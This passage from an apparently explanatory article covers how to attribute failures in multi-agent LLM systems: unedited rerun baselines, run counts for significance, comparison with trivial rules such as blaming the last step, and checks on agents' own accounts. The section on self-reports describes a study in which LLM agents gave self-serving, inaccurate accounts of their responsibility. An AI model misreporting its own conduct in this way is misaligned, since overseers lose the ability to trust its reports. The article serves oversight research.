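Rerunning could explain some of the gains. Restoring an earlier state and running the rest again reached 58.21% overall, hardly better than no repair. But on applications built with the LangGraph framework, it reached 80.33%, compared with 77.33% for Dittany, so Dittany's improvement there is weak evidence that its diagnoses were correct.

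### Repeat the runs

A failed run may succeed the second time by chance, even at a temperature of 0. Sun and colleagues point out that a model accessed over the internet can still give different answers to the same prompt.

DoVer's rule of two successes in three runs does little to guard against luck. If a run has a probability q of succeeding after a useless edit, the rule validates that edit with probability 3q² − 2q³. This is 10% when q is 0.2 and 50% when q is 0.5.

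If every edited trial on GAIA had the same 17.6% chance of success, the rule would validate about 8% of the hypotheses. It validated 16%, so the successes were concentrated in certain trials. Either the edits worked well there, or those trials would often have succeeded without them. Unedited reruns from the same points would distinguish the two explanations, but Ma and colleagues report none. They tried two methods that criticised and then revised the final answer, and neither rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks. This suggests that extra effort at the end was not enough, but it does not show whether resuming from the middle without an edit would have worked.

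The investigator therefore needs unedited reruns as a baseline, and enough runs of both kinds. Suppose the system fails in 60% of runs with agent A and 50% without it. The number of runs needed for each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385 runs per condition.

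Testing more agents requires more runs. If ten agents have no effect and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have an effect at the 5% level. A simple correction is to test each agent at the 0.5% level, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81.

| Failure rate with the agent | Failure rate without it | Runs per condition, one agent tested | Runs per condition, ten agents tested |
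|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 385 | 653 |
| 60% | 40% | 95 | 160 |
| 60% | 30% | 40 | 67 |
| 60% | 20% | 20 | 34 |

Testing ten agents for a 10-point difference would take about 7,200 runs, even if all ten comparisons share one baseline. With only 20 runs per condition, an unclear result does not show that an agent had no influence.

Measuring beliefs instead of success or failure can reduce the number of runs needed. If the group's mean belief has a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs, detecting a change of 0.10 takes about 36 runs per condition.

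When a language model produces the attribution, the investigator should also repeat it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs each model several times, ranks the suspected steps by how often they appear across runs, and compares this ranking with one built from several people's judgements. If the leading suspect changes between runs, the investigator should treat the leading candidates as hypotheses to test.

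### Compare with trivial rules

A method can score well without identifying any causes, because responsible agents and steps are often easy to guess. Suppose three agents write 50%, 30% and 20% of the messages, and each agent's share of responsibility for failures matches its share of messages. Always blaming the agent that wrote the most messages would be right half the time, compared with a third for random guessing, so a method with 50% accuracy would be no better than counting messages.

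Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested always blaming the last step, without reading the log. This was right 67–96% of the time on their data, which came mostly from single agents helping simulated customers.

The labels explain this result. In 530 of 596 failures, the agent never made the goal unreachable. It stopped trying, and by convention the decisive step was where it gave up, usually at the end. On failures where replaying the run could confirm a decisive step, blaming the last step did little better than chance.

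Naagarajan and Streif compare attribution methods with simple rules that always choose the first, middle or last step. They select the best rule on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half, repeating this over many splits. A method's gain is its accuracy minus the rule's score. None of the methods they tested beat the best rule on failures where the agent gave up, but several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

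For group beliefs, the investigator might add a rule that attributes the outcome to the agent whose starting belief was closest to the group's final mean. In the three-agent example, this rule selects A, whether A persuaded the others or all three drifted towards 0.75 independently. So if a method also selects A, that doesn't show it can detect influence. The method has to do better than the rule on runs where their results differ, including planted cases in which nobody influenced anyone.

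### Check the agents' own accounts

Asking agents who was responsible takes little effort, but their answers may be poor evidence of what happened. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* with 400 pairs of Llama-3.3-70B agents instructed to have different attitudes to risk.

In each round, both agents chose one of nine locations. Locations further along offered a larger reward but a higher risk of attack by a predator. The midpoint of the two choices became the pair's location, and the agents shared the result. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. The researchers compared the agents' ratings with those of 764 people who had played the same game.

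The ratings were partly accurate, because agents that had made the riskier choice rated themselves as more responsible. After a success, an agent's rating of its own responsibility rose by 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each step by which its choice was riskier than its partner's. After an attack, it rose by only 0.036. For people, the increase was smaller after a success (0.042) than after an attack (0.066). The agents' ratings therefore reflected who had taken the risk less strongly after a failure, when an investigator would most want to use them.

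Agents also claimed slightly more credit for successes than blame for failures. People whose choices gave more weight to their partner's outcome showed less of this bias. In agents, the correlation between that weight and the bias was only −0.15, and it shrank to a statistically inconclusive −0.04 once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues conclude that the ratings were largely unrelated to how agents compromised, and warn against relying on self-reports for oversight.

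This evidence comes from one model playing one game, and it concerns a general tendency to compromise rather than the cause of a particular error. Still, an agent that reports being fair to its partner may not behave fairly.

An investigator can use self-reports to decide what to test first. If C attributes its change of answer to A's laboratory report, the investigator can delete the report and rerun C several times. If C reaches the same answer just as often, its account was wrong or the report was not necessary for that answer. The investigator should also try deleting messages that C did not mention, since C may have failed to report some influences.

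### Choosing a method

The method and the strength of the conclusion depend on what the investigator can access. Each claim in the table applies only if the attribution has passed the checks available in that situation.

| Situation | Method | Strongest claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Trace the error through the log, repeat the analysis and compare it with trivial rules | This agent or step is a plausible source of the error |
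| Can rerun the system | Edit or remove the suspected agent, message or claim, with unedited reruns as the baseline | This change alters the failure rate by a measured amount under these conditions |
| Open weights | Delete the message and rerun the receiver, then replace small sets of activations and compare their recovery ratios with those of similar sets | The message changed the receiver's answer, and these activations can reproduce much of the effect |
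| Very large population | Replace random groups of agents, the shared model or the common instructions, and repeat the whole run | This group or shared factor changes how often the outcome occurs |
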